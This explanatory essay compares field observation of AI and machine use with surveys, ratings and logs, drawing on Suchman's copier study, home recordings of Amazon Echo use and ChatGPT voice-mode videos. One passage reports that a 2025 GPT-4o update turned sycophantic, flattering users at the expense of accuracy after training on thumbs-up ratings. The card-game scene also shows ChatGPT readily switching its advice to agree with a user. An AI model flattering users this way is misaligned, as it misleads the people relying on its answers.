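# Watching people use AI: field observation compared with surveys and user ratings

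## Four ways to learn how people use an AI assistant

Ethnographic observation means watching and recording what people do in their ordinary setting, usually with some interviewing. The method comes from anthropology. Researchers have used it for decades to study what people do with machines at work and at home, and more recently to study AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT that answer requests in ordinary language. The companies that build these assistants rely mostly on three cheaper kinds of evidence. Self-report is what people say about their own behaviour in a questionnaire, interview or estimate. User ratings are responses such as a thumbs-up or a satisfaction score. Conversation logs are stored records of what users typed or said and what the system answered.

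These sources can give quite different pictures of one event. In an invented example, an employee has to tell a colleague what a contract commits their firm to. She is short of time, so she copies the contract into a chatbot, asks for a summary and pastes the result, unread, into an email. The summary gives the notice period as thirty days. The colleague, who knows the contract, walks over and tells her it is ninety. She apologises and sends a correction. Later that afternoon, a rating box appears in the chatbot's window and she clicks four stars out of five.

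### What each source would hold

Suppose she gets a questionnaire a month later. She ticks "weekly" for how often she uses the chatbot, "usually" for whether she checks its answers, and "fairly satisfied". All three answers may be sincere, but the contract appears in none of them. A good interviewer would learn more by asking about the last time something went wrong. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about using chatbots and similar agents. One described much the same habit when short of time: "I just copy and paste it without thinking about the feedback". So people can report careless pasting themselves, but the interviewers didn't learn what the particular error was, who caught it or how often it happens.

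The four-star rating is harder to interpret. The employee may have been rewarding the speed or the tidy prose, or she may have forgiven the mistake. Developers get even less feedback from most conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4 percent contained any feedback from the user, much of it as terse as "wrong". Asking users directly for feedback can disrupt what they are doing, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of those messages to improve a model helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The employee sent no follow-up message because she got the correction from a person.

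Ratings can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal probably contributed. The signal was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

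A log contains much more detail. It would hold the contract, the request and the faulty summary, so an analyst who compared the summary with the contract would find the wrong notice period, which no questionnaire or star rating could reveal. But the log ends with the assistant's answer, so it looks the same whether the user reads every line and leaves satisfied or reads nothing. An analyst may also never read the conversation. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed personal details before the researchers received the data. Language models then sorted the conversations into categories, and the researchers analysed only those categories and some simple measures, reporting nothing on groups of 200 users or fewer. These steps help protect privacy, but they would also hide a single faulty contract summary.

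Some researchers bypass the companies through data donation, in which users agree to share their stored conversations. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their self-reported age, gender and other traits. The self-reports matter because inferring users' traits from text alone is unreliable. When a language model tried to do so from these conversations, it misidentified half of the women as men.

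Even a complete chat history doesn't show what happens to the text after it leaves the chat. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of generative AI at work, a project lead at a software company describes AI-written meeting notes that omitted assigned tasks and turned passing remarks into new ones. Another worker edits AI text and may add a grammatical error so that colleagues think a person wrote it. Neither consequence would appear in the chat log. Both accounts are self-reports, which is another reason not to dismiss interviews.

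An observer at the employee's desk would see her paste the summary without scrolling through it, hear the colleague correct her, and be able to ask why she then clicked four stars. No other source covers this whole sequence. But the observer would probably not know the summary was wrong until the colleague spoke. If nobody had noticed the error, the observer would have recorded the task as quick and successful.

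### Why people misreport what they do

Recall error is misremembering what one did, how often, or how long it took. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 44 studies that compared people's estimates of their digital media use with logs of their actual use. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so the estimates accounted for about a seventh (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use. The average estimate fell within 5 percent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, which rules out any simple correction. All of this evidence concerns amounts of use, mostly of phones and social media, so it does not show that people misremember a striking event such as an embarrassing email. It does suggest caution about any survey figure for hours or frequency.

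Social desirability bias is the tendency to report what looks good and leave out what looks bad. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas looked for it by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60 percent said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did, according to *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, a University of Chicago article on the study. The two figures should be close, since every respondent is also somebody's peer. When the researchers showed undergraduates the result and asked them to explain it, the students mostly cited shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work.

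That explanation is plausible but unproven. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, noted that students may instead overestimate how much everyone else uses AI, and the survey included no record of actual use to show which explanation is right. Office workers also face this pressure. *Configuration Work* (2025) describes some who hide or play down AI use that their employers have not approved.

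Even honest people with good memories can give wrong answers. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people can report what they attended to. When asked about something they never attended to, they have no memory to consult, so they infer an answer instead. Without the colleague, the employee would have had no memory of an error. She would have said no if asked whether the chatbot had made mistakes that week, however the question was worded.

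Needs can be just as hard to report. *Principles of Contextual Inquiry* (1997), a chapter written for product designers, describes a customer who refused to use a manual's index because "It's never in the index". He could not say what he had looked up and failed to find. When the designers watched him search, they saw him trying words from his own trade, while the index listed the parts of the system. His complaint was accurate, but he could not explain that he needed an index in his own vocabulary. Several of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem with chatbots. They could tell that an answer was wrong for them but could not say what was wrong with it. The employee with the contract might be best served by a link from each line of the summary to the clause behind it, but on a feedback form she would more likely write "be more accurate".

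### How an observation study runs

Field observation starts with permission, which 18F's *Contextual inquiry*, a short guide for US government teams, advises getting from both the supervisor and the person being observed. This is harder than arranging interviews. McDonald's *Studying Actions in Context*, a review of shadowing as a research method, notes that managers who would happily give up an hour for an interview may balk at someone closely watching their work and their dealings with colleagues. The contract on the employee's screen also contains other people's business, which makes permission harder still. Once researchers have permission, they can observe in several ways.

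Shadowing means following one person through their normal activity and noting what happens, including interruptions and work away from the screen. The researcher goes along to meetings and coffee, for anywhere from one shift to a month, and asks questions that prompt a running commentary. McDonald puts a typical day's notes at 8,000 to 10,000 words, which partly explains why such studies are small. Shadowing is the technique most likely to catch a colleague walking over, because the researcher is there all day, not only while the person is using the chatbot.

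Contextual inquiry is narrower. The observer picks one kind of work, watches it where it happens, and questions the person as they do it, somewhat as an apprentice would. *Principles of Contextual Inquiry* describes a secretary who, when asked how she started her day, could only say that she checked her messages and got started. When asked to do it, she looked for a note from her boss on her chair, checked the answering machine and the fax, and only then made coffee and turned to the copier. Every morning she dealt with anything urgent first, but she had not thought to mention this rule. An observer would interrupt the employee just after the paste and ask to see that step again. The drawback is that the question may prompt her to go back and read the summary.

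In a think-aloud session, participants say what is going through their mind while they work on a task, often one the researchers have set. Ericsson and Simon held that this doesn't change people's thinking as long as they voice only what they are already attending to, but that asking for anything more can change it. But later experiments found that talking generally slowed people down and, on some tasks, changed how accurate they were. A set task also removes much of what mattered in the contract episode, since the participant has no real deadline and no colleague waiting for the email. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* that generative AI can give different answers to the same prompt, so two participants given the same task may see different summaries, one right and one wrong. Researchers therefore need to keep a record of what each person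 saw, in an office as well as in a laboratory.

Video analysis replaces or supplements the observer's notes with recordings of the room or the screen. Reeves (2011), in *Studying social organisation with video*, describes how researchers usually watch everything, log what happens when, gather the segments where something of interest recurs, and transcribe those closely. The most detailed form is conversation analysis, in which researchers study recorded talk turn by turn, with pauses timed, to see how people make sense of each other or of a machine. Replay lets researchers catch things that pass too quickly for anyone taking notes. Reeves warns, though, that findings come from understanding the setting, and that footage is only an aid to that understanding. A screen recording would show that the employee never scrolled through the summary, but not whether she had read the contract the day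 before.

Whatever the technique, researchers then code their notes or recordings by labeling sections, for example "uses answer unread" or "colleague corrects", so that they can compare them. Some researchers choose the labels in advance. McDonald describes a 1950s study in which observers followed 56 foremen in a car plant for a full day each and recorded every incident on the same six dimensions. Fixed labels make counting easy but can't cover problems nobody expected, so other researchers develop labels from the notes as patterns appear.

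The last step is to check the interpretation with the person observed. *Principles of Contextual Inquiry* describes an accounts clerk who kept a sheet of account numbers beside her screen. The numbers may have been necessary and hard to remember, or they may have been a leftover from paper ledgers that the software could drop. Those two interpretations lead to different products, and the sheet alone could not show which was right. The chapter says that people in the middle of a task rarely agree to a wrong interpretation, though it warns that "Umm . . . could be" means no. It bases this claim on its writers' experience and reports no test of it. It also follows from Ericsson and Simon that the employee can confirm why she was in a hurry but cannot confirm an error she never noticed, so someone has to read the contract to find it.

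Field observation is subject to the observer effect, a change in people's behaviour caused by their knowing that they are being watched or recorded. McDonald concedes that researchers can neither rule it out nor measure it in a shadowing study, and cites managers who believed they had been gentler with their staff while a researcher was present. As a partial check, researchers can ask participants how normal the day was, or count remarks like "what are you writing?" and see whether they become less frequent. The person being shadowed often gets used to the researcher, but a colleague who drops by once does not. The employee might well have read her summary if she had been watched, in which case observers would see less carelessness than there is. Judging the size of such effects requires evidence from particular workplaces. *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens* (Hu, Mahmood and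 colleagues, 2025) lists observer effects, expense and small samples among the main reasons to look for other methods.

### Which kinds of misuse an observer could see

Misuse is use that harms the user or others, and there are three kinds. The employee's was unwitting over-reliance, because she delegated more to the chatbot than its reliability justified and did not know it. Of the three, observers can most easily see this one, since people have little reason to hide what they do not realise they are doing.

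People also use a system for things outside its purpose, which becomes misuse when it harms someone. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. An observer can spot such uses when they happen in the open, but an office study will miss the ones that happen at home.

Observers will almost never see deliberate abuse, such as using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, because someone planning fraud will refuse to have a researcher at their desk or will behave while the researcher is there. Logs are a better source for this kind of misuse, and developers already look hard for it. At the time of the sycophancy episode, for example, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. Observation is therefore most useful for the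 kinds of misuse that such tests were least designed to catch.

### The test for each case

Whether people are using a photocopier or a coding agent, we can judge what watching them added by asking what the observers found, whether a survey or rating could have found it, and what the observers could not see. The second question is the hardest. A fair answer compares observation with the best survey that someone could realistically have run, rather than with a basic question such as "Are you satisfied?"

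In the contract episode, the observer sees the employee paste the summary without reading it, and sees the correction that followed. A star rating could not have revealed either. A careful interviewer might have heard about both, since people do admit to pasting without checking, and an analyst with the log could have found the wrong notice period. The main advantage of observation here is that it connects the error, the unread email and the four-star rating. It doesn't show how many other employees do the same, how many wrong summaries were never corrected, or whether the employee would have sent this one unread if no one had been watching.

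## The Xerox photocopier help system, filmed in use

Around 1980, Xerox customers began complaining that one of the company's new office copiers, the 8200, was "too complicated". The machine could feed itself a stack of pages and print on both sides of the paper. Xerox had advertised it with a figure in a scientist's white coat and the promise that users only had to press a green button. As Lucy Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), customer service managers took the problem to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, where she was a doctoral student in anthropology. The complaint came with no details, and it puzzled the designers, who considered even an advanced photocopier fairly simple.

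Suchman began by spending about 20 hours in offices, watching people use the copier for the first time. They were plainly confused, and she admits in a footnote to her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), that she was just as confused as they were. She concluded that the customers had a real problem and that she would need video to understand it.

She and Austin Henderson, a computer scientist, then had an 8200 installed at PARC and filmed colleagues trying to use it. MIT Technology Review's *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (1998) describes one film in which the computational linguist Ron Kaplan and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spend an hour failing to make double-sided copies. A Xerox executive who watched it said, "You must have got these guys off the loading dock." The film made it hard to blame the trouble on users' lack of technical ability.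 Xerox later replaced the 8200's flashing error codes with a display that pictured where the trouble was. According to the magazine, the friendlier design helped cut the average time for clearing a paper jam from 28 minutes to less than one.

That film is better known, but the thesis analyses a second set of recordings. Other researchers at PARC had meanwhile built a computerised "expert help system" to guide people through using the copier. A timeline by Henderson and Johnson (2025) lists a 1981–82 "expert coach" called Bluebonnet under Richard Fikes's name. Suchman filmed people using the copier with this kind of help.

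### How the system chose an instruction

The help system ran on a computer with a screen attached to the copier. The user first answered questions about the job, such as whether the original was bound, whether to copy both sides and how many copies to make. The program used the answers to select a plan, a fixed procedure for that job, and displayed it a few instructions at a time. Each set ended with an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover or selecting Start on the screen. That action brought up the next display.

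The program worked backwards through the plan. After each action it could detect, it checked whether the last step was done. If not, it checked the conditions for that step, and if one was missing, it returned to the earlier step that would supply it. In one recording, two users had copied a page from a bound journal and decided to copy it again at a reduced size. They had left the journal on the glass with the cover closed. Because the cover was closed, the program skipped the loading instructions and went straight to the Start button. One user had correctly predicted this because the button had appeared the time before, but the program kept no record of their earlier actions. It also could not detect whether the journal was there, only that the cover was closed.

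The machine could often detect only the last action on each display, so the designers assumed that a user who completed it had followed all the instructions. If someone misunderstood an earlier instruction but still completed the last action, the next display would appear and seem to confirm that everything was fine.

### Why Suchman filmed beginners in pairs

Suchman wanted participants who had never used the system, partly because its designers meant it to be self-explanatory. Beginners also have to work visibly to make sense of a machine, which experienced users do too easily for anyone to notice. She chose tasks that had given new users trouble in offices, then left the participants to do them.

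Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs but did not require it. Two people working together have to agree on what to do, so they read instructions aloud, ask each other what a word refers to and say what they think has just happened. A researcher can hear their reasoning without asking them to think aloud. Working in pairs also affects what people say, because they talk partly to reassure or persuade each other. She acknowledged this but deliberately left it out of her analysis, which concentrated on how the pair dealt with the machine.

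She doesn't say how many sessions she recorded. The excerpts in her analysis carry eight different tape numbers, but some conversation appears under both 21 and 210, and some under both 22 and 220. The excerpts therefore come from at most six recordings, or only three if the first two digits identify the session, as the duplicates suggest.

### A breakdown in four columns

Suchman set out each transcript in four columns. The first held everything the users said and any actions the machine could not detect. The second held the few actions it could detect. The third recorded what the machine showed or did in response, and the fourth gave the designers' reason for that response. The two middle columns contained everything that passed between the users and the machine. By comparing the outer two, Suchman could see where the users' understanding differed from the one built into the program.

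The table below condenses one of her examples. Two users wanted four copies of a three-page unbound document. The screen displayed an instruction to put all the pages in the automatic feeder, but there is no sign that they read it. Earlier copiers had taken one page at a time, and the users loaded only the first page.

| Users' actions the machine could not detect | Users' actions it could detect | What the machine showed or did | Design reason |
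|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first page as a job of its own | Put one page in the feeder | Showed the instruction to press Start | Paper in the feeder means that the document is loaded |
| Look for the Start button on the copier, then find it on the screen | Select Start | Made four copies, then showed that the copies were made and the originals should come out | The job is complete |
| One asks whether it made "four of the first", looks at the screen and says "Okay" | Take out page one | Showed the instruction to collect the copies | The feeder is empty, so only the copies remain |
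| Ask whether the screen tells them to put the next page in yet | Put in page two | Showed the instruction to remove the originals | Paper in the feeder means that the originals are still there |
| One says she has moved the original and put in the next | None | Kept the same instruction on the screen | The user must empty the feeder to finish |

By the end, the users had loaded page two and expected to start copying it, but the program could not continue until they removed it. Suchman calls this kind of trouble a "garden path". The mistake happened in the first row, but neither the users nor the machine had any sign of it then. The screen moved on to the next instruction, and four good copies came out.

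A person who knew the copier would have caught the mistake at "four of the first", because those words show there are more pages. The user looked at the screen as though for an answer. Its message that the copies had been made was true whether she meant one page or the whole document, so it seemed to confirm what she thought.

Arguably, the program just lacked a check. A designer could have made it ask whether there were more pages, and Suchman accepts that such a test is easy to imagine. She replies that an observer needs no such test, because the observer can hear what the users are trying to do. A designer has to foresee each misunderstanding to write a test for it. Her reply explains why similar problems would keep appearing, but it doesn't show that a designer with enough recordings couldn't prevent most of the common misunderstandings.

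### Two-sided jobs and the wrong lid

Another pair, by contrast, thought something had gone wrong when it hadn't. They wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The automatic feeder could not take a bound original, so they had to copy each page once on the glass, put that loose master copy in the feeder, and then make all five. When a single copy of the first page came out, they took it for a failure. "What do we do then?" one asked. The screen correctly showed the next step for making the master copy, but this didn't help them because they thought they had already gone wrong.

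An earlier display had explained the two stages, but the pair evidently had not understood it. Later they guessed that the machine would produce the missing four copies by itself. They waited 11 seconds, then decided they had to repeat the whole process five times. The instruction they still needed to follow, to lower the feeder until it latched, was at the bottom of the screen. They had apparently read this as tidying up at the end, but it would have taken them to the second stage.

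On another tape, two people had finished the master copy and tried to make the two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order. They tried again without changing their answer that the document was bound, because they thought of themselves as still copying the same bound document. They now had a loose master copy to work from, but the program sent them back to the instructions for making one. They tried opening and closing the lid, hoping the machine would register the step as done. Suchman points out that this would have worked if they had also opened and closed the smaller cover inside. Eventually they changed the answer to "not bound".

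Users had trouble with that inner cover on at least three of the tapes. The instruction was to slide the "document cover" to the left, but they shut the whole lid instead. This returned the copier to its earlier state, so the screen again showed the instruction to open the lid. One user remarked that she had not slid anything, only "banged it down", but her partner took the change of screen to mean they must have done it correctly.

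Suchman explains this with findings from conversation analysis. In conversation, people expect a reply to respond to what they have just said or done, and users brought this expectation to the copier. They treated a new instruction as approval of their last action and a long silence as a sign that they had left something unfinished. When the machine repeated an instruction, they might do the action again or look for a mistake. None of these readings was right when the machine had gone back a step because the users had undone it. Suchman argues that this doesn't happen in human conversation, so beginners had no reason to suspect it.

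### Plans and situated action

Suchman's broader aim was to challenge the theory, held by many artificial intelligence researchers at the time, that purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan. On this view, a machine could interpret what someone did by working out which plan they were following. Suchman proposed that all action is situated, meaning that people work out what to do from their circumstances. A plan helps them do this but doesn't determine each move.

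She illustrates the difference with a shopping list, an example she takes from the philosopher John Searle. The list specifies what the shopper should bring home, but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between brands. Similarly, one pair at the copier followed the plan throughout but had to work out for themselves what it meant. Told to lift "up and to the left", they struggled with a latch until they saw from the picture that the whole top of the machine was supposed to move.

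In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) argues that even when everything goes to plan, carrying out the plan takes skills and judgements that no plan fully specifies. She rejects a common reading of her work, that plans work until something unexpected happens and people improvise only then.

The recordings are good evidence about this help system but weaker evidence for the general theory, because much of the trouble came from how little the machine could detect. It had few sensors and could not understand speech. A program built on the same idea of plans might have done much better with more information. Suchman also supports the theory with sociological research into how people understand each other and follow instructions.

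### Could the complaints have revealed this?

The customers were right that the copier was hard to use, but Xerox could not tell from the complaint "too complicated" what to change. Better questions would have uncovered some of the causes. One pair who had been shutting the wrong lid eventually realised their mistake and explained it clearly on tape, so an interviewer could probably have got the same explanation from them that afternoon.

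The pair who wanted five copies would more likely have reported that the machine made only one. Engineers who believed them would have looked for a defect that did not exist. The pair with the three-page document could not have reported their original mistake while they still thought it was a success, though they might have complained that the copier would not accept page two. The machine's signals would not have helped either, since they showed a loaded document, a press of Start and a completed job. Chat logs have a similar gap because they also keep only what reached the machine.

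Suchman's 20 hours in offices had already shown that watching people was not enough by itself. She found the causes by replaying the recordings, listening to what users said and comparing it with the rule behind each response. The fourth column, which lists those rules, would be much harder to fill in for a chatbot, because nobody writes a separate rule for each of its answers.

### A staged study, and the problem of repeating it

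The examples in Suchman's 1987 book, based on her thesis, come from a laboratory study, as Rooksby (2013) points out in *Wild in the laboratory*, though people often discuss the book as fieldwork. Rooksby adds that the book contains criticisms of ethnography. Suchman calls the work "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" into how people follow instructions, and distinguishes it from a study of copying during an ordinary working day.

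That limits what the recordings can establish. An office worker who got one copy instead of five might have asked a colleague or gone to another machine, and would probably have learned the procedure within a week. Suchman also chose jobs she knew were difficult, so her tapes cannot show how often people made these mistakes in normal use. Being filmed may have made participants more patient or careful, but it is less likely to have caused the garden path, since they did not know they were doing anything wrong.

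Rooksby argues that studying the social side of computer use does not require leaving the laboratory. Suchman's study partly supports him, because she found the causes of users' trouble with the copier in staged sessions, after failing to find them on office visits. But she had learned from those visits which jobs to stage.

Repeating the study exactly would now require rebuilding the copier and the prototype help system. Even then, researchers would not know how many sessions to run, and they would have no fixed set of categories to apply. Suchman deliberately avoided one because she thought that controlled experiments and ready-made categories were premature, since they require researchers to know already what they are looking for. She valued video because colleagues could inspect the same events and disagree with her interpretation. Readers of the thesis can check some of her interpretations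 against its long transcripts and the text of the displays, but they cannot check how she selected the excerpts or how many sessions went smoothly.

Suchman's method is easier to repeat, and researchers have since made comparable recordings of people using voice assistants at home. They could also test some of her explanations with more people. For example, if people read a new instruction as approval, they should notice fewer of their own mistakes when a system shows the next instruction than when it stays on the current one. An experiment could measure that difference, but her recordings can't.

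Suchman returned to the book in 2007, adding footnotes and new chapters but leaving the original text almost unchanged. She regretted some of her wording but thought the argument held equally well two decades later, including for newer conversational systems. Her interest had moved from whether people and machines are fundamentally different to how people draw the line between them in particular situations. In her 2021 afterword, she still saw "notably little progress" towards machines that could take part in social interaction.

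Chatbots have since made part of that judgement out of date. If the pair with the bound document had typed that they wanted five copies and got one, a current assistant could have explained that the first copy was only the master. But they said it to each other, so a system that receives only typed messages would still have missed it, as the copier did.

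## Voice assistants recorded in the home

Unlike the copier, a voice assistant has a microphone and could use what people in the room say to each other, but the Amazon Echo does not use most of it. The Echo is a speaker that plays music, sets timers and answers questions through Amazon's assistant, Alexa. When someone says the wake word, "Alexa", it treats what follows as a command.

For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues gave each of five households an Echo for about a month to hear the conversation around people's voice commands. The households were three couples and two families, each with two parents and two children. Four households put the Echo in a kitchen or dining area, and one put it in a living room.

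### A recorder with a one-minute memory

The team recorded only sound, giving up the richer detail of video, because they wanted to follow the Echo's use for weeks and couldn't predict when a household would speak to it. Other researchers had filmed families watching television or eating, but those activities happen in one place and at fairly predictable times.

Martin Porcheron built a separate device for this, the Conditional Voice Recorder, from a conference microphone and a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The microphone was always on, but the device kept only the last minute of sound in temporary memory. When it detected "Alexa", it saved that minute, including whatever led up to the command, and recorded one more. If someone said "Alexa" again during that second minute, it kept recording for longer.

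The recorder showed a blue light when it was listening and a red one when it was recording. People could switch it off with a button, but this doesn't establish what guests and children had agreed to. *Talking with Alexa at home* (Porcheron and Reeves, 2018) reports that the recorder had difficulty with some accents, so the team adjusted its sensitivity remotely. They also made it restart every night in case it had crashed or someone had forgotten to switch it back on.

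The five households produced over six hours of audio in thirty days, or less than three minutes per household per day. The recordings contain more than 883 requests to the Echo, many of them in longer sequences of related requests, of which the team counted 185. Continuous filming would have meant searching through a great deal of footage for those few minutes. But the researchers sometimes struggled to tell from sound alone what else was going on, and Porcheron and Reeves concede that "a video camera would have been useful!" People often said aloud what they were doing, which helped.

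### Dinner with the Kents

The published analysis follows one family, given the pseudonym Kent. Susan and Carl had two children aged about ten, Liam and Emma, and had owned the Echo for roughly a week. While the family was eating dinner on Mother's Day, Susan said she would like to play Beat the Intro "in a minute", and Liam said, "Oh no." In the game, players name a song from its first few seconds.

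Susan said "Alexa" anyway and paused for about a second before naming the game. Carl quietly said "yeah" during the pause. The game didn't start. Carl reminded Liam that it was Mother's Day, and Susan told him to keep eating his "orange stuff". Carl added the green stuff to the list and was naming the brown stuff when Susan tried the command again.

Carl tried next. "It does it for you," Susan said, but five seconds of silence followed, and Emma said that "she" hadn't liked that. Then Emma tried. Carl wondered aloud, between her "Alexa" and the rest of her command, whether the game was really called Beat the Intro. This time the Echo asked whether she wanted to hear a station for "b b intro". Emma said no. "We played it the other night!" Carl protested. Susan tried again and got another four and a half seconds of silence.

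They eventually played the game, and afterwards Emma asked her mother to get a "normal quiz". Susan said "set us a family quiz", and the Echo replied that it couldn't find the answer to the question. Emma repeated the request almost word for word, as did Liam, who had not wanted to play the first game, adding "please". All three used the word "set", which the researchers think the Echo did not recognise as a way to start a game. Carl tried "family quiz" and then "enable family quiz". The Echo then offered a game called Neil Family Quiz, and Susan said "YES!"

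At another point, Susan was looking up the name of a quiz on her phone, and Emma took the chance to ask for music. This was part of a running joke in which the children played things their parents didn't want to hear. Susan told her to hold on, but Emma repeated the request more loudly and the music came on.

The Kents used the Echo together at the table, so no one person was "the user". They took turns trying the same failed command, suggested reasons for the failure and competed for control. They also went quiet for one another, and after only a week they had learned that the gap after "Alexa" was a good time to interject. Meanwhile, the parents were trying to get a child to eat his dinner. Susan told the family what she wanted before she told the Echo, which shows that a command can need some preparation when other people will have to live with the result.

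### What Amazon's own record would have held

*Using Amazon Alexa APIs as a Source of Digital Evidence* (2020) describes how Amazon also stored the audio of each command indefinitely, sometimes with background noise. The clips were detailed enough to tie a command to a particular voice, but someone had to do the matching. For *ESCAPE* (2017), researchers downloaded the records of two Echoes in a two-person household. To find out who had made each request, they labelled a sample by hand and trained a program to label the rest.

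An analyst with records like these could have heard the Kents ask for the same game several times in different voices, and might well have taken them for a family eager to play. Liam said "oh no" in the minute before the first command, and the coaxing came in the minutes after it, but Amazon's clips would leave out nearly all of this. Carl's question about the name of the game might have survived because he asked it just after Emma's wake word, but the analyst would have had to guess whom he was asking. If the Echo failed to detect a wake word, which may explain some of the long silences, Amazon would have had no record of that attempt.

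Amazon's records, however, showed how the Echo had transcribed each request, which the recorder could not capture. *Talking with Alexa* (Reeves and Porcheron, 2018) describes a New Year's party in another of the five households, where someone called Isabel in the paper asked for "some New Year's music". The Echo played jazz. "This is not what we wanted," she said, laughing. The records showed that the Echo had transcribed her request wrongly, but the people at the party could not tell this from its response. They could only conclude that it had chosen the music badly. The researchers needed both the recording and Amazon's records to establish what had gone wrong and how people dealt with it. Suchman's four-column transcripts served a similar purpose in her study of the copier.

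A survey could have found part of this. As Porcheron and colleagues acknowledge, Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen had already learned from interviews that people expected far more of voice assistants than the products could do. Any of the Kents could have told an interviewer that the Echo was bad at starting games. But a satisfaction survey sent to the account holder would have reached only one of four people, and probably not Liam. Even a survey of the whole family would probably not have identified the word "set" as the problem, because none of them seems to have suspected it until Carl tried something else.

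### Replies that people can use

Like the people at Suchman's copier, the Kents treated silence as a sign of trouble, but they couldn't tell from it what to change. The Echo's apologies helped little more, because they wrongly called Susan's instruction a "question" and didn't include the words the device had transcribed. Porcheron and colleagues therefore recommend that a device indicate what it picked up, what it is doing about it and what might happen next. They also ask designers to check whether a response gives users a way to continue, and whether a command would be awkward to say in front of other people.

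A follow-up article, Horizon CDT's *Getting it done with a voice interface* (2020), contrasts the apology with the question about "b b intro". The question was based on a mistake, but it let Emma hear the mistake and reject it.

The dinner only modestly supports this advice. After Emma's "no", the family still didn't know how to start the game, and Susan's next attempt also failed. In the quiz episode, Carl had already switched to "enable" before the Echo said anything useful. The recommendation is sensible, but showing that it works would take an experiment in which families get different replies to the same failed command.

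The researchers also object to the term "conversational interface". People talked about the Echo and around it, but they did not treat its responses like a person's. When it referred to Susan's instruction as a question, nobody took this as a comment on her phrasing, and they just tried again. The researchers would prefer designers to think about requests and responses rather than imitating conversation. "Requests and responses" was a fair description of Alexa in 2017, but a few dinners with one product can't show that it applies to every machine that talks.

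The examples in *Voice interfaces in everyday life* (Fischer, Reeves and Sharples, 2018) all come from the Kents in about their second week, so they cannot show how often such scenes happened elsewhere or whether the family's patience lasted. The researchers present them as illustrations of what they heard across all five homes, where they collected data between December 2016 and April 2017. Readers can check some of this because the researchers published anonymised transcripts and offer the audio to other researchers on request.

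Others have since used the recorder on a larger scale. For *First users' interactions with voice-controlled virtual assistants*, Barthel, Helmer and Reineke (2023) collected about 5,500 commands from sixteen people new to voice assistants, along with the assistants' own recordings. The recorder can also affect how people behave, a problem that Hector, Niersberger-Gueye and colleagues discuss in *The 'Conditional Voice Recorder'*. Parents may be gentler when they see its red light, for example, although Emma evidently still took over the music while being recorded.

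### Whispering around ChatGPT

An assistant built on a large language model would probably interpret "set us a family quiz" correctly the first time. But in an open-ended spoken conversation, it has to detect whether people are talking to it, a problem the Echo's clumsy wake word mostly solves.

In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied what people do about this. They compared 2022 videos of 100 encounters with Pepper, a talking robot in a French museum, to 11 videos from 2025 of people in Brittany using ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on a phone. Pepper followed scripted rules and ChatGPT generated its answers with a language model, but both apparently waited for speech followed by a silence, then responded. Anything said within range could therefore count as input, whoever it was meant for.

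At the museum, a visitor leaned towards the robot Pepper when he wanted it to hear him and spoke softly to his companion when he didn't. He had more trouble ending the conversation. He said goodbye three times, and Pepper answered the third with "hello". The pair gave up and walked off talking to each other.

ChatGPT picked up speech better, so people had to be more careful about speaking near it. In one video a beginner, Cédric, holds a phone while ChatGPT teaches him a card game. He asks how many cards each player gets. Guillaume, who knows the game, holds up three fingers and mouths "trois" ("three"). Cédric asks ChatGPT again, and it says that players generally start with ten. A third player, Adrien, murmurs "ten cards?" and Guillaume shakes his head and mouths "trois" again. When Cédric tells ChatGPT that his friend prefers three, it says three is perfect to start with, and Adrien smiles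 and laughs quietly.

The stored conversation would show a learner mentioning a friend's preference and an assistant accommodating it, but not that the experienced players doubted the original advice or that one of them found the sudden agreement funny. Cédric might sincerely have given the session a good rating. The players were trying to keep ChatGPT from interrupting, not to keep secrets from it. They didn't mind the phone's camera capturing their gestures, since the camera didn't set off a response.

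"Adrien" is Damien Rudaz, the paper's first author, who both played and filmed. He knew the others and had told them what he was studying, so the murmuring is weaker evidence than it would be from strangers, although Guillaume came up with the silent "trois" himself.

In one video, a woman who has lost her central vision to macular degeneration uses a voice assistant for the first time, to have ChatGPT read her a newspaper. She says "yes", "alright" or "okay" at natural breaks, as people do when listening. Five times, ChatGPT starts its next sentence and cuts itself off. One time she whispers "yes", and the reading continues. After the fifth interruption, she twists her mouth and clicks her tongue. She makes no more of these small responses in the several minutes that remain, and there are no more interruptions.

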